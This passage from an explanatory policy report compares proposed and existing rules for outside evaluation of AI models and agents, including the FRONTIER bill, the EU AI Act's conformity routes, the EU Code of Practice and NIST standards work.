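The FRONTIER bill, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives, would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the bill. METR's staff already work inside Anthropic on similar terms, but at the company's invitation. A legal requirement would remove the evaluators' fear that a harsh report might end their access, at least if the company could not replace them with more lenient evaluators.

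A second House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is a discussion draft dated June 2. One part covers "Transparency, Independent Verification, and Whistleblower Protections," and another covers the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's main office for testing AI models. Combining them makes sense because verification needs methods, which CAISI could develop. However, the prospects for any federal law are poor. Trump opposes one, and Duball describes Congress as at an impasse.

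Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can inspect and fine the brokers. Its authority comes from the law, which requires most brokers who do business with the public to join, and a government regulator supervises it. An AI body without such backing could publish tests, but a company that failed them could leave.

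Musk would rather have rival companies test one another's models, including three or four of the leading Chinese ones. Rivals have the skills and computing power to do this and little reason to be lenient, though they have a reason to exaggerate the problems they find. Few companies would show a competitor their training methods, so this might work for testing finished models but would hardly work for auditing a company's internal practices.

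Under an executive order from June, a developer can choose to give federal agencies up to a month with a leading model before releasing it, so that they can check it for threats to national security, as Newsday (2026) reported. Because this review tests the model, it would not show whether the company had followed its safety framework.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. She wants measurement standards, ways to alert the right people when a check fails, and a duty to fix what testers find. The accord partly creates that duty by requiring the board committee to see that problems get fixed, but the committee answers to the company. Unless someone can order a repair or delay a release, even a compulsory audit might document a problem without getting it fixed.

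### The EU AI Act's two routes to conformity

The EU AI Act comes closest to ordinary product rules for manufacturers. Before putting a high-risk AI system on the market, the provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. The provider can show this in two ways, only one of which involves an outside party.

Under *internal control*, the provider carries out the whole assessment itself. It checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and confirms that the way it designs and monitors the system matches the documentation.

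Under the other route, a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has approved for the task, examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can ask for more evidence or run its own tests. It can also see the training data and, if other means are not enough, the trained model. It issues a certificate and returns for periodic audits.

The route depends on what the system is for:

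- Systems for hiring, education, credit scoring, essential services, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and the courts use internal control.
- Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, can use internal control only if the provider has fully applied the official European standards or an equivalent set by the European Commission. Otherwise a notified body has to be involved. For police and immigration uses, a public authority takes its place.
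- AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through the existing checks for that product, which often include a notified body.

For most of the uses on the Act's list, the company assesses itself. If the refund agent's maker built a version that decided which customers could buy on credit, that version would probably be high-risk, and the maker could sign the declaration without an audit. This is still self-declared conformance, but it differs from a page on a website because the law sets the requirements, the provider has to keep the declaration and the documentation for ten years, and a national authority can demand to see them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking these duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving misleading information to an authority or a notified body. In each case the maximum is the higher of the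 two amounts, or the lower for smaller companies.

The provider chooses and pays its notified body, as plants in Gujarat did with their auditors. The body must be independent of the provider and its competitors, and a national authority supervises it, but the Act doesn't provide for random assignment or repeat checks by a second body.

Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. If the system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications. A provider might argue that this exception covers an agent's growing memory, so that a year of saved notes would not require a new assessment. The Act doesn't mention persistent memory, so authorities would have to decide whether saving notes is "learning". The Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts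 to poison their training data, keep logs automatically, and limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later ones. Article 14 covers human oversight.

None of these assessments is compulsory yet. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the duties for the listed uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. For the ordinary refund agent, the main duty under the Act is to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system.

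### External evaluators in the EU's Code of Practice

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties under the Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must evaluate the models and reduce the risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can show that they comply.

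The Code contains the clearest commitment to outside evaluation of any text in force. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. It can do without them if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

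The second exception may matter a great deal because so few teams can do this work. It also gives companies an incentive to set demanding qualifications and then report that no one met them, though having to explain themselves to the EU's AI Office limits that incentive. The AI Office receives the company's full report on the model, including any outside evaluators' reports, while the public gets at most a summary.

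Signatories to the European Code also give independent evaluators free access to the model after release for further study and promise, subject to certain conditions, not to retaliate against them for publishing their findings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, although it has promised the White House an outside auditor.

Evaluators under the Code test models but don't have to check whether the company followed its safety framework, so their work would usually be an external assessment rather than an audit. Under the Code, loss of control is a risk to be assessed, and tests should take account of the tools a model can use. The Code therefore covers agents, although it has no separate chapter on them.

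| Instrument | What the company must publish | What an outsider must check | Who sees the result | Consequence of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Roadmap for controls | Whether controls operate as intended | Board committee | None in the accord |
| SB 53 | Framework; report on each new model | Nothing | Public; some reports only to the state | Up to $1 million |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Nothing | Public; a state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
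| EU AI Act, internal control | Entry in an EU database for most listed uses | Nothing | Authorities, on request | Up to 3% of turnover, or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, notified body | The same, where it applies | Quality management and technical documentation | Provider and authorities | The same; 1% or €7.5 million for misleading the body |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries, where needed | The model, with two exceptions | EU AI Office | Fines under the Act |

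### Standards for agents in preparation

Auditors working under any of these rules need criteria, and the criteria for agents are still at an early stage. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, is responsible for this work. In January 2026, CAISI asked the public how to secure AI agents and took comments until March 9. In February, it started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, shared technical protocols and security research. NIST has also been adapting its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. All of this guidance is voluntary, though buyers often copy NIST's controls into their contracts.

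A February NIST concept paper addresses the narrower question of how an agent should prove its identity and permissions. Such proof would help with a problem in the refund agent's approval log, which can show that Maria's account approved a refund but not that Maria did. If the agent and every script had their own credentials and could not use hers, an auditor could at least rule out that the software had approved its own request.

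In Europe, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing standards that providers can use to show conformity with the AI Act. The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment on October 30, 2025. Others cover risk management, cybersecurity, accuracy, and a combination of logging, transparency and human oversight. They apply to high-risk AI in general, not specifically to agents. Once the EU formally recognises a standard, authorities presume that a system that meets it also meets the matching part of the Act. A recognised standard on human oversight would therefore also determine how much a provider has to prove about that oversight in a self-assessment.

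ISO and IEC have been drafting guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. It contains advice rather than requirements, so nobody could certify the refund agent against it. An auditor could still use parts of it when agreeing on criteria with the agent's maker.
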